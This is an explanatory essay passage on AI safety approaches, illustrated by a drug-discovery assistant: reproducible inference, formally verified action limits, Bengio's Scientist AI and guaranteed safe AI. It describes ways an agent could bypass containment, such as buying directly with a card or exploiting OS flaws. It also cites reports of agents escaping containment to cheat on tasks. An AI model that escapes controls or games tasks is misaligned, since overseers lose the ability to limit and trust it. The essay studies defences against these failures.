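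In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order changes mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches of varying size (quoted in Willison, 2025). The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. The company argued that this is not the main cause, because a model's calculations usually contain no additions whose order depends on which one finishes first.

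Thinking Machines Lab released versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells AI tools for editing code, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it, with about 34% overhead.

Output can be reproducible without being predictable, as Turing's program on the Manchester computer illustrates. Someone who has never asked the drug assistant about a compound can't predict the answer without running the assistant, and a small change in the wording of the question may change the answer. If a reproducible assistant wrongly labels a compound safe, it will repeat the error every time anyone asks the same question.

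The company can then replay the session that produced the false statement, changing one thing at a time to find out what prevents it.

The company can make the assistant's proposals reproducible without giving up variety. An assistant running at a temperature of 0 would propose the same compound 1,000 times. The company could instead run it at a higher temperature and save the pseudo-random generator's seed for each run. The assistant could then propose 1,000 different compounds and reproduce any of them later.

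### Limits on actions

Another approach leaves the model free to think and write anything but restricts what it can do. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study the software between a model and the outside world, which carries out the model's requests, such as sending a message or deleting a file. They prove that this software follows its rules whatever the model requests.

Suppose the drug assistant can search the literature, run simulations and order tests, but may never spend more than $50,000 in total. The software has to keep a running total and refuse any order that would exceed the limit. If the assistant has spent $49,500 and requests another $1,000 test, the software does not place the order.

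The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action on the permitted list, in any order. It then shows that a simplified version of the software follows the rule for every possible sequence of requests, and that each step of the real software matches a step of the simplified version. Because the proof makes no assumptions about the model, it holds whether the model is error-prone, highly capable or adversarial.

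Moon and Varshney applied this method to PocketFlow, a small program for building AI agents. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the program Dafny checked the proofs. A correctly proved rule can still be useless. For example, "the assistant never spends less than nothing" would be easy to prove but wouldn't protect the company's money. So their system includes tests to reject rules that are empty or don't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

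The guarantee depends on every action going through the verified software. If the assistant also has a web browser and the company's credit card number, it can bypass the spending rule by buying things directly. Faults in the operating system could also let it bypass the rule. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and they recommend adding ordinary isolation as a second barrier. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks.

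This method can't prevent false statements. The software can stop the assistant from changing a patient's prescription, but if the assistant may send messages to doctors, it can still write that a dangerous compound is safe. The company could reduce the risk by letting only its toxicology department approve compounds and having the pharmacy system block any that lack approval. A false message might still mislead a doctor, but the pharmacy system wouldn't release the drug.

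Where a good idea needs a forbidden experiment, a person can approve that experiment separately, so these limits should cost the assistant little creativity.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a new kind of model rather than add safeguards to an existing kind, as the designs so far do. Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* that Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no goals of its own.

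In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose that the system first sort its training data into established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and things people have said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example that fits the drug company well. If a company states that its product is safe, the system records that the company made the statement, and the Predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe. An ordinary language model that has read the same claim in many advertisements might learn to repeat it.

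A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that bear on a question, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. Suppose the question is whether a compound will damage the liver, and the Explainer suggests that the compound may block a certain enzyme. If the Predictor puts the chance of that at 20%, the chance of damage if it does at 60%, and the chance if it doesn't at 5%, the overall risk is

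0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, or 16%.

Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release the answer by comparing the odds of harm with and without it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will cause serious harm, so the system replies "noprediction". If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold.

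Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero explains why with the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training is supposed to give the Predictor no such incentive, because developers score it only against a fixed set of data.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

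chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* and *C* should be small, because large-scale harm would take many coordinated errors that training never rewards, but they don't measure either.

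The proof doesn't cover the drug company's main worry. According to a summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". But if nobody has recorded a rare side effect, even an honest Predictor may give a falsely reassuring estimate. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power from their guarantee.

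Scientist AI should be able to produce new ideas. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as sampling and weighting candidate theories, so it also combines a generator with a checker. An unlikely hypothesis does no harm as long as the Predictor gives it a low probability.

It is less clear whether the system could carry out a long project, such as the attack on AES, which took many days of choosing what to try next. If creative thought requires pursuing goals, Bengio and colleagues put that pursuit in separate code that people can inspect and the Predictor can block. But their proof covers only the Predictor, not an agent built around it, so it applies less as the system works more like an independent researcher.

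*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection to using Scientist AI as a guardrail for a more capable agent. If Scientist AI is good enough to judge everything the agent does, the company might as well use it for the whole job. A possible reply is that judging an idea is sometimes much easier than coming up with it, though judging a drug's long-term safety may not be easier than coming up with the drug.

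The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that critics also worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because other systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that Scientist AI need not cost more and that he has found a way to turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to provide a quantitative guarantee of how a system will behave. It argues that testing can't rule out failures nobody has thought to test for. It compares AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

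The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof that nothing forbidden will happen or an upper limit on the probability that something forbidden will.

For the drug company, the world model would describe how compounds act in the human body. The specification might require the chance of serious liver damage to be below one in 10,000, and the verifier would have to show that every compound and dose the assistant recommends meets this limit.

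This is the only design here that directly targets the false safety claim, but its guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model leaves out a dangerous interaction with a common painkiller, a patient can die even if the proof is flawless. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in a world model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. No existing model of the human body comes close to meeting these requirements.

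Requiring proof also rules out some safe behaviour. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some safe behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a related loss when developers turn what an AI system has learned into verified code. A physicist could write down how she steers a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother. If an assistant could recognise promising compounds in a way that was similarly impossible to write down, a rule that it may use only verified code would take away that ability.

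The company can avoid most of that loss by requiring proof only for what reaches patients. The assistant could then use any guess to choose compounds for the laboratory, where the worst likely outcome is a wasted test.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such verified "gatekeepers". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on tools for proving properties of software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity. Proving things about software is easier than proving things about medicine because people wrote the rules that software follows.

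The drug company could use those tools to guarantee something narrower, for example that a hospital pump never delivers more than the maximum dose a doctor has entered. That would protect patients from a faulty pump, but not from a wrong maximum that a doctor entered because the assistant had told her the drug was harmless.
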